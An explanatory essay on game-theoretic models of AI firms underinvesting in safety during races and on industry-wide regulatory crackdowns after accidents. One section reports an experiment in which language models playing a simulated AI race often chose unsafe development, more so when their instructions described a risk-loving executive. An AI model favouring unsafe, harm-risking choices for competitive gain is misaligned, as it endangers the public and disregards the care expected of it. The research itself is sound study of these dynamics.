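# Underinvestment in AI safety followed by punitive regulation, and how to avoid both

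## The two-part problem and the game theory needed to follow it

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time that a company devotes to making its AI systems less likely to cause harm. Competition between AI companies can reduce this investment. If an accident follows, the government's response can reduce it further, because restrictions that apply equally to every company don't reward the companies that were careful.

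The problem begins when several companies are developing similar systems and one of them cuts back on testing to gain a few months. Its rivals do the same so as not to fall behind, and all of them end up investing less in safety than they would have chosen together. This is a race to the bottom. Then one of the systems fails in public, and the government, under pressure to act, imposes a crackdown, meaning restrictions on the whole industry regardless of each company's record. The crackdown may be over-regulation, meaning that the benefits lost outweigh the harm prevented. Even if it isn't, it puts careful firms, which invested in safety, under the same restrictions as careless firms, which did not. Executives who expect this have less reason to invest in safety in the first place.

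Scholars have mostly studied the two parts of this problem separately. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety even when they would all prefer to invest more. The work on enforcement is older and concerns factories and pollution. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled the interaction between a firm that can comply or evade and an agency that can be flexible or strict. Potoski and Prakash (2004), in *The Regulation Dilemma*, concluded that leniency in return for honest self-policing serves firm and government best, but only if both keep to the arrangement. They also concluded that rigid enforcement can give firms a reason to evade.

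No single theory covers both underinvestment in safety and punitive regulation, but the two are linked because the prospect of regulation can affect how careful firms are. Askell and colleagues argue that firms have a reason to be careful because releasing an unsafe product could bring burdensome regulation. Scholz observed that after a well-publicised catastrophe, agencies under public pressure are likely to crack down on all firms, including those that have cooperated. If governments behave this way, the prospect of regulation gives firms much less reason to be careful, because being careful would not exempt them.

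"Race to the bottom" can also mean a race between governments to attract business by loosening their rules. In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and found that such a race requires firms that move across borders in response to differences in rules, and governments that write their rules to influence those moves. Both conditions hold only rarely. AI companies can relocate more easily than most, and in *AI Regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024) expect competition for leadership in AI to force a trade-off between the risk that companies exploit differences between countries' rules and the risk that rules fragment across countries. The race in the two-part problem is between firms. It can happen within one country under one set of laws, and the crackdown that may follow tightens the rules.

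### Two firms as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The decision-makers are called players, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. In this example, two AI firms, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or careless with their next system. The illustrative payoffs below represent each firm's expected profit after allowing for accidents, lawsuits and lost customers, with A's payoff first in each cell.

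| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A is careless** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both firms are careful, their products sell well and seldom fail. If only one is careless, it reaches the market first and takes most of the customers. If both are careless, neither gains a lead and both have riskier products.

If B is careful, A earns 6 by being careful and 8 by being careless. If B is careless, A earns 1 by being careful and 3 by being careless. Either way, A earns 2 more by being careless, so carelessness is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms are careless and each earns 3. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own. Each firm would earn 6 if both were careful, so economists say that mutual care "Pareto-dominates"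 this outcome.

Any table with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues at the RAND Corporation play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners tempted to confess. The four payoffs are usually called temptation (here 8), reward (6), punishment (3) and sucker (1). The dilemma can also involve more than two firms. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) sets out the general case: if carelessness is dominant for every player, and every player would prefer universal care to universal carelessness, then universal carelessness is the only equilibrium.

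The table covers only the two firms. A cost that falls on someone outside a decision is a negative externality. Askell and colleagues illustrate it with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Because firms do not bear such costs in full, even the level of safety that A and B would choose together may be too low for the public. Effects on outsiders also matter for deciding whether the firms should escape their dilemma. Companies in a price war face much the same dilemma, but their customers gain from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists to keep that kind of competition going. A race to the bottom on safety can hurt both the firms and the public. Firms that agree not to undercut each other on safety can still compete on everything else.

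Talking would not get A and B out of this problem, because A does better by being careless even if it trusts B completely. Suppose A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*. A's expected payoff is then 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 5*p*, if it is careful, and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*, if it is careless. The payoff from carelessness is higher by 2 at every value of *p*.

The payoffs have to change, and a penalty is the obvious way to change them. If a careless firm expects to lose more than 2 to the penalty, it would do better to be careful, whatever its rival does. The expected loss is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, so a regulator that catches one careless firm in four needs a penalty above 8, the most a firm can earn in this game. With better inspection, a smaller penalty would be enough. The remedies for a prisoner's dilemma are therefore enforcement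 and the verification that makes it credible.

### One different payoff

Suppose courts judge a firm by what others in its industry do. When B is careful, its practice shows that care was feasible, so a careless A can expect to pay 3 in damages. When both are careless, courts have no better practice to compare them with, so neither expects to pay damages. Only the temptation payoff changes, from 8 to 5.

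| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **A is careless** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Carelessness is no longer dominant, because A does best by being careful if B is careful (6 against 5) and careless if B is careless (3 against 1). The game has two stable outcomes, mutual care and mutual carelessness, and both firms prefer mutual care. This is an assurance game, also called the stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone.

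Here A's best choice depends on *p*, the chance it assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is worth 1 + 5*p* to A, as before, but being careless is now worth 3 + 2*p*, so care is the better choice only when *p* exceeds two-thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is as likely to be careful as not expects 3.5 from care and 4 from carelessness, so it chooses carelessness, even though it would much prefer both firms to be careful. Two well-meaning firms can end up with 3 each simply because neither is confident enough that the other will be careful.

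B may be able to raise A's confidence above two-thirds, without anyone paying a fine, by showing A its test results or letting an outsider inspect its work. One firm can also go first. If B sees that A is being careful, B will be careful too, because that earns it 6 rather than 5. This fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where B would get 6 by being careful but 8 by being careless. Askell and colleagues list trust among five factors that favour cooperation, and add that when a company visibly increases or reduces its trust in a rival, the rival tends to do the same in return.

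Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt is worse than the reverse. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some of the changes that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. A government that penalizes firms in a stag hunt wastes some money and effort, and may over-regulate, but the firms will be careful. If it relies on dialogue and published promises when the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will probably break those promises.

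Nobody has measured the payoffs, so it is hard to say which table better describes the position of real AI companies. The tables also simplify the choice. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies can invest in safety to varying degrees, that a company may underinvest without foreseeing the result, and that rivals may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

### Playing more than once

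AI companies release one system after another, and a firm that cuts its testing this year will face the same rivals next year. Each firm can therefore be careful as long as its rivals are, and threaten to stop if they stop. The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next period is worth today. With a discount factor of 0.8, a payoff of 10 next year is worth 8 now. The discount factor can also represent the probability that there will be a next period, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this hardly changes the mathematics.

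Return to the first table, the prisoner's dilemma, and let both firms follow a simple rule: be careful until someone detects carelessness, then be careless for good. A firm that breaks the rule gains 2 at once, since it earns 8 instead of 6. If someone detects it, it loses 3 in every later period, since it earns 3 instead of 6. Dasdan proved the exact condition for the rule to hold, assuming that nobody raises a false alarm. With discount factor δ and a probability ψ of detecting a careless firm, it is

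(1 − δ) × gain from carelessness ≤ δ × ψ × loss per period.

With a gain of 2, a loss of 3 and certain detection, the firms can sustain mutual care if δ is at least 0.4. The minimum rises to about 0.73 if the chance of detection is one in four, and to about 0.87 if it is one in ten. Weak monitoring can therefore undermine mutual care just as impatience can, and a firm that cares a lot about its future may still cheat if it doubts that anyone will notice.

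Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game, a resemblance Askell and colleagues also note. Suppose δ = 0.8, detection is certain, and each firm chooses between following the rule and always being careless. If its rival follows the rule, a firm averages 6 per period by following it too and 4 by always being careless. If its rival is always careless, the averages are 2.6 and 3. A therefore does better by following the rule if it thinks the chance that B will follow it is greater than one in six. The outcome now depends on trust, which made no difference in the single encounter.

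Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because permanent carelessness is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. A known last round is another problem in theory, because fully rational players would be careless in that round, therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Experiments suggest that people seldom reason so far back. Rapid progress is a more practical worry for AI. Askell and colleagues note that if one company could pull far ahead of the others, the race would be more like a single encounter, and a threat about next year would have little effect.

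### Adding a crackdown

The effect of restrictions depends on which firms they cover. Suppose the government imposes restrictions that lower a firm's payoff by 3 in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table. If they apply only to careless firms, the payoffs to carelessness drop from 8 and 3 to 5 and 0. Being careful then gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does (6 against 5, and 1 against 0), so the race ends. If the restrictions apply to every firm, all four payoffs drop by 3 and carelessness is still ahead by 2 in both columns, so the firms are worse off without becoming more careful.

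That example assumes that the crackdown comes whatever the firms do. In practice, a firm's care may make the triggering accident less likely, which gives the firm some incentive to be careful. The incentive is weak because the firm alone bears the burden of its care, while every firm in the industry benefits from the lower risk of a crackdown. If A's care cuts the chance of a crackdown by 20 percentage points, A gains 0.6 on average but gives up 2. A's care would have to cut the chance by about 67 percentage points to make up for that loss, and a single firm is unlikely to have that much influence in an industry of ten firms, any one of which could cause the accident.

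## How competition pushes safety investment below what firms would jointly choose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of racing AI developers, showed how the value of finishing first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Later authors have worked out how dangerous carelessness has to be, and how large the prize for winning, before rivals invest less in safety than they would jointly choose. They also describe conditions in which rivals are careful without any rule, and others in which a rule would make them too cautious.

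### A race for one large prize

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to dominate a field of AI. A careful developer needs *W* rounds of work to finish. A careless one skips the safety work and moves *s* times as fast, finishing in *W*/*s* rounds. Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, and developers that finish together split it. A careless developer has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned.

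The developers also earn money from product sales in each round, and careful ones pay for safety work. In a short race, these amounts hardly matter. In the main example, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while product sales earn the two developers a combined 4 per round.

Han and colleagues compare what each developer earns per round on average. If both are careful, each gets half the prize after *W* rounds, or *B*/(2*W*) per round. If both are careless, they also split the prize, but they reach it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so each averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*). A careless developer racing a careful one takes the whole prize and averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*, while the careful one gets next to nothing. Two careful developers therefore do better than two careless ones when

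*B*/(2*W*) > (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

That is the condition for care to be the better joint choice. To find out what developers would actually do, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory. They modelled a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more. In such a population, care is likelier to take over from carelessness than the reverse if it earns more against a rival that is equally likely to be careful or careless. Adding up the payoffs against both kinds of rival gives

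*B*/(2*W*) + 0 > (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* + (1 − *p*)*sB*/(2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. The dilemma arises between them, where the developers would earn more if both were careful but imitation leads them to be careless. Including developers who start out careful and then copy their rival doesn't change the thresholds, because a careless rival takes the lead in the first round and keeps it.

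The table shows each developer's expected payoff at four levels of risk, as a multiple of what it earns when both are careful.

| Chance of disaster, *p* | Both careful | Careful against careless | Careless against careful | Both careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

At a risk of 0.5, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk, *p*, passes two-thirds, a developer facing a careful rival does better by being careful too (a payoff of 1 against 0.9 in the third row), so the game becomes an assurance game. At a risk of 0.7, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will be, but at 0.9, 18% is enough. The same race can therefore be either of the games in the previous section, depending on how likely carelessness is to ruin the firm that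 tries it.

More competitors make the problem worse because it is more likely that at least one developer is careless, and that developer wins the race. When Han and colleagues extended the model to more than two teams, the upper threshold rose and the zone in which developers chose to be careful on their own disappeared.

### When forced caution costs more than it saves

In the first row of the table, two careless developers earn 1.2 each and two careful ones earn 1 each. A rule that made both careless developers careful would therefore reduce their expected earnings by a sixth. By the model's measure, such a rule is over-regulation whenever *p* is below 0.33. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and warn regulators to find out which zone a race is in before they slow it down.

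The warning depends heavily on how welfare is counted. The paper adds up the developers' earnings, so a disaster costs society only what the developers lose. It also tests a version in which the racers share the damage, and in a short race the boundaries stay the same, but neither version counts people outside the race. If we add them and assume each disaster also costs them as much as one developer earns when both are careful, the threshold for joint welfare falls from 0.33 to 0.20. If it costs them ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.04. Counting outsiders' gains from having the product early would raise the threshold again.

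The zone also depends on averaging the prize over the length of the race. A developer that finishes in two-thirds of the time gets 1.5 times as much per round, which makes sense if it can start another race immediately. If the prize comes only once and is worth about the same a year earlier or later, *s* drops out of the first condition. Two developers splitting a fixed prize would then do better by being careful at any risk above zero. The case for leaving low-risk races alone is therefore good where speed creates value and failures harm few outsiders, but much weaker for a technology whose failures could be catastrophic.

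### Racing for a prize of negative value

In that model, a careless developer mainly endangers itself. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead considers a catastrophe that harms everyone, whichever firm causes it. Firms in this model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

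A firm with no rivals can weigh these two effects against each other. When a firm has rivals, spending on speed also increases its chance of winning at their expense. Only one firm can be first, so these gains cancel out across the industry, but each firm still pursues them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

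They also found that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there first, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

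Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 50 to the firm that builds it first, a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10, so no firm would want to build AGI alone. If two equally matched firms race, each expects −25. A firm that drops out while the other continues expects −40, so each stays in as long as it believes the other will. If neither raced, both would get zero and neither would have a reason to start, which makes this an assurance game.

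This may help explain why heads of AI companies warn of disaster and ask for regulation while they keep building. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that such requests needn't be public-spirited, since firms may want common rules that relieve the pressure to cut safety. In this model, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly may also get its rivals to slow down.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of catastrophe when the market is below the critical size and raise it when the market is above it. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety particularly when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, at least if the model's assumptions about incentives are right. The result is theoretical,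 and nobody has measured the critical size or whether the AI industry has passed it.

### Releasing a product before testing it

Firms also have to decide when to stop testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system immediately or after testing it for one period. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays *L* in liability and then withdraws it. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when its rival enters. Developers who use similar methods tend to produce similar flaws, so if one firm's system is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too.

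Choi and colleagues concentrate on systems that would lose money on average if released untested. Take the simplest case, in which testing catches every unsafe system. Two firms acting together would wait, because early release adds expected losses and teaches them nothing that a test wouldn't. Acting separately, each can gain by going first, since it then has the larger market share if both systems turn out to be safe. If the two periods count equally, their payoffs imply that a firm whose rival is waiting should release early when

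(*k* − ½) × (chance that both systems are safe) > expected loss from early release.

When the rival also releases early, the two firms split the market and each bears half the loss, so the advantage of releasing early has to exceed only half the expected loss.

If a system has a 30% chance of being unsafe and the liability is 3, releasing it early loses 0.2 on average (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3). In this example, the first firm to release keeps 80% of the market. If the two firms' systems have unrelated flaws, both are safe 49% of the time and going first is worth about 0.15. That is less than the 0.2 loss but more than half of it, so each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out. If the systems have identical flaws, both are safe 70% of the time and going first is worth 0.21. Each firm then releases early whatever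 it expects the other to do, and each ends up 0.1 worse off than if both had waited.

The main conditions for premature release are thus a strong first-mover advantage and similar technology across firms. Choi and colleagues think AI has both. Firms with more users collect more data for improving their products, better in-house models speed up work on the next ones, and customers find it costly to switch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the size of these advantages varies by application. Firms' technology is similar because most developers build on a small set of shared techniques.

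Competition can also make firms too slow. If tests are unreliable and the two firms' systems are alike, each firm can learn most about the safety of its own system from its rival's release, so each may hold back, hoping the other will go first. In the model, firms shift from racing to waiting in this way as the chance of an unsafe system rises. At still higher risk, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

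### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

In these models, firms race partly because they want to beat each other and partly because each bears only some of the harm it risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate these two causes. In the model, three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, as AI progresses from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all three. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning it.

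Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan explains the gap by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the delay must cut cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75 points. The contest for the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing lab accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

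The table shows the contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, under two assumptions about how dangerous full-speed development is. This share depends on which cause one removes first.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

The order matters because each cause multiplies the effect of the other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Removing either cause would therefore slow the labs a great deal.

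These percentages come from a calibrated model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match that share. Since the other causes could not produce a race that fast, the model was almost certain to give the contest a large role. The more useful finding is that the shared hazard becomes the larger cause, on average, when the danger is lower.

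Gan's model is also more about speed than safety investment, because it fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power. Raising that share to 25% for every lab reduced the risk from 75% to 54%, but the labs offset part of the gain by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. Adding labs also increased the share of computing power each one spent on capability research, from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95%, the maximum, with four. Both Gan's approach and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues link more competitors to more risk, although Gan's labs each keep their own computing power as others join, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divided a fixed total.

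### People and language models in the race game

Researchers have paid people to play a simplified AI race, since they can't experiment on rival AI companies. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players did not know which round would be the last.

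The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or 50 points in a tie. Each round also paid a small amount: 1 point each if both players chose safe, 2 each if both chose unsafe, and 2.4 to the unsafe player and 0.6 to the safe one if they differed. A winner who had made unsafe choices could then lose everything, but a player who finished behind could not. The chance of losing everything was the winner's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

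Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who were always safe would each earn 59 points, whatever the cap. Two who were always unsafe would each expect about 61 points at the 10% cap, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Both players therefore do far better at the higher caps if both are always safe. But against a rival who is always safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize, and even at the 90% cap it carries only a 10% risk of losing it, so always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three caps. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the strategies Fernández Domingos and Han considered is to start safe and then copy the other player.

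In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table compares the share of unsafe choices made by people, by five of the models and in an evolutionary simulation of the game. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Unsafe choices (%) | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
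|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |

People were more careful than the simulation at the two lower caps and far less careful at the highest. They were no safer at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would be. Also contrary to the researchers' expectations, people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, was somewhat less careful than the other two.

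The rival's last move did predict unsafe play. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads because each firm responds to the others. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to be unsafe, but the estimate was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han didn't plan either test in advance. In another regression, which allowed for differences between pairs, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed significance, so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that were careless for other reasons.

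The language models differed from each other much more than the average player differed from the simulation at low risk. Over the first five rounds, Pham and colleagues found that rates of unsafe development ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 responded most strongly to the risk, choosing unsafe development almost always at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a few patterns of play. The exception was GPT-5.4-nano, with about half of its games fitting no common pattern.

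The same payoffs produced mostly careful play from some models and mostly careless play from others. The models' instructions mattered even more. Pham and colleagues described each company's executive in one of six ways, from very cautious to very fond of risk, and switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-loving raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter as much as the incentives.

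Larger races did not clearly support the prediction that more competitors mean less care. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payoffs. It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report that check for the seven models they compared with people.

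How people play for a £2 prize is also weak evidence of how a board of directors would treat a decision worth billions. The game leaves out customers, public harm, communication and regulators. It does show that people can be careless even when the personal risk is high and they would earn far more if everyone were careful, which is the central claim of the race models.

### Where safety already pays

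A race to the bottom happens only when a firm gains more from speed than it loses by being careless, which isn't always the case. In a long race, the final prize is so far off that firms care mostly about current sales. Han and colleagues model the chance that customers discover careless development and stop using the product for that round. With the payoffs in their example, if customers never discover carelessness, always being careful prevails over carelessness only when the risk of disaster is above 0.64. If customers discover it half the time, care prevails at any level of risk.

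Customers can make developers more careful than is best for the developers as a group. If carelessness is discovered half the time and the risk of disaster is below one-third, two careless developers would still earn more than two careful ones. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, but their suggestion is based only on the developers' earnings.

A firm's own losses can have the same effect as its customers. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test, raising the liability for an unsafe system from 3 to 4 increases the expected loss from early release to 0.5. Going first is worth at most 0.21, so both firms wait without any rule on testing, even if their systems have identical flaws.

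These rewards work best for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to trace to one company. A chatbot that keeps giving wrong answers will lose customers, but a flaw that causes one disaster in ten years may not lose its developer any sales until the disaster happens, and limited liability caps the company's losses at what it owns. The rewards also have less effect when the prize is large. In the short race, the same 50% chance of discovery left the dilemma in place, because a few rounds of lost sales are trivial beside the prize. The human experiment gives another reason for caution, since raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no measurable difference to how people played.

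Whether firms are careful also depends heavily on what a careful firm gains when its careless rival fails. In the short race, Han and colleagues assume that the careful developer gains nothing, even if disaster strikes the leader. If it took over the whole prize instead, care would prevail once the risk of disaster exceeded about 0.54, rather than 0.78, and the range in which firms are careless against their joint interest would shrink by more than half. A reputation for safety would then be valuable when a rival lost its own. But if the disaster turned customers and governments against the whole industry, the careful developer would have no prize to take over, and the threshold would return to 0.78.

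## How one firm's accident can bring restrictions on a whole industry

After an accident, a careful firm may win its careless rival's customers, or it may come under the same new restrictions as the rival. The outcome depends largely on the government. Officials may restrict a whole industry because the accident has changed their view of it, or because voters will blame them if they don't. Both reasons are usually present, but they justify different amounts of regulation.

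### What officials can infer from one accident

Officials seldom know how careful an industry is, so they judge it partly by its accidents. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that an industry is careless, and that a careless industry has a 10% chance of a serious accident in any year, compared with 1% for a careful one. Among 1,000 such industries, 200 would be careless, and 20 of those would have an accident within the year. Of the 800 careful industries, 8 would have one. After an accident, the chance that the industry is careless is therefore 20 in 28, or about 71%.

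One accident may be enough to justify restrictions. Suppose restrictions would do society 1 unit of harm, and would prevent 2 units if the industry is careless and none if it is careful. They are then worth imposing whenever the chance of carelessness is above 50%, so one accident would change the right decision even for officials who ignored public opinion. In about 29% of cases, though, officials would be restricting a careful industry that had been unlucky.

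A safe year changes beliefs much less than an accident does. In the same example, one year without an accident lowers the chance of carelessness from 20% to 18.5%. After an accident, it would take about 24 safe years to bring the figure back to 20%. This may help explain why rules tighten suddenly and loosen slowly. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), a study of large projects, describes nuclear safety standards as escalating with each major accident.

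The calculation assumes that all firms are equally careful. If they use the same designs and train their staff in the same way, an accident at one is good evidence about the rest. If each firm chooses its own precautions, the accident reveals little about its rivals, and the chance that any given rival is careless stays near 20%. An investigation can help show which is true. If it finds a faulty part that every firm uses, that is a reason for an industry-wide rule, but if it finds that a manager ignored warnings, that is a reason to act against one company.

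### Why officials may go further than the evidence

Scholz observed that agencies under public pressure after a catastrophe crack down on cooperative firms too. That pressure may not match the evidence. The victims of an accident are easy to identify, but people who would have gained from a product that never reached them usually don't know it, so officials get little credit for preserving those benefits.

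Suppose a restriction prevents one accidental death a year but causes three other deaths, for instance by making heating more expensive. If voters blame officials for every accidental death but for only one in ten of the others, officials who impose the restriction avoid blame for one death a year and take blame for an average of 0.3. Officials who want to be re-elected are therefore safer imposing it, even though it is over-regulation if we count deaths.

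An anecdote about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant suggests how one accident can lead to restrictions on a whole industry. President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, reportedly told his staff that the accident was minor. According to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024), he would not say so in public because he worried about the anti-nuclear wing of his party.

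Public pressure can also correct rules that are too weak. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes how US electric utilities, their regulator and a friendly committee of Congress shared an interest in light regulation of nuclear power until campaigners and politicians broke up this alliance in the 1970s. Reactors whose operating licence review then took 1% longer had about 0.4% fewer reportable safety incidents a month once they were running, after allowing for age and technology. Benson cautions that the data can't establish cause and effect, but they are some evidence against treating all politically driven regulation as waste. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* likewise treats the Three Mile Island accident as a case in which the public successfully demanded protection, and considers how people might respond to a major AI accident.

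### Why the threat may not make firms careful

The threat of a crackdown gives a firm only a weak incentive to be careful, because its rivals share the benefit of its care, as in the earlier two-firm example. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a similar problem with an industry's shared reputation, since most of the damage from one firm's accident falls on its competitors. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects this problem to be severe in AI because competition is so strong.

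Suppose each of five firms has a 4% chance of an accident in a given year if it is careless and a 1% chance if it is careful. The accidents are independent, and any accident brings a crackdown on all five firms.

| Number of careful firms | Chance of at least one accident | Reduction due to the latest firm to become careful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | |
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.5 points |
| 2 | 13.3% | 2.6 points |
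| 3 | 10.6% | 2.7 points |
| 4 | 7.8% | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.9 points |

Now suppose a crackdown costs each firm $100 million. A firm lowers its own expected loss by about $2.5 million if it alone becomes careful, and by about $2.9 million if the other four already are. If all five become careful together, the chance of a crackdown falls by 13.6 percentage points, and each firm's expected loss falls by about $13.6 million.

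If care costs a firm less than $2.5 million, each firm is careful without any agreement. Between $2.5 million and $2.9 million, the firms are in an assurance game, and between $2.9 million and $13.6 million, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above $13.6 million, care isn't worth its cost to the firms even jointly, though it may be to the public. With ten firms, the prisoner's dilemma covers a wider range, from $2.7 million to $24 million.

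Restricting all five firms also gives them no more incentive to be careful than penalizing only the firm that had the accident. If the government imposed the $100 million loss on that firm alone, being careful would save a firm 3% of $100 million, or $3 million, whatever its rivals did. That is slightly more than it gains under the threat of a crackdown, and an accident would cost the industry $100 million rather than $500 million. To make an $8 million precaution worthwhile, the government would need a sanction of about $267 million on the one firm, or restrictions costing each of the five firms as much as $314 million.

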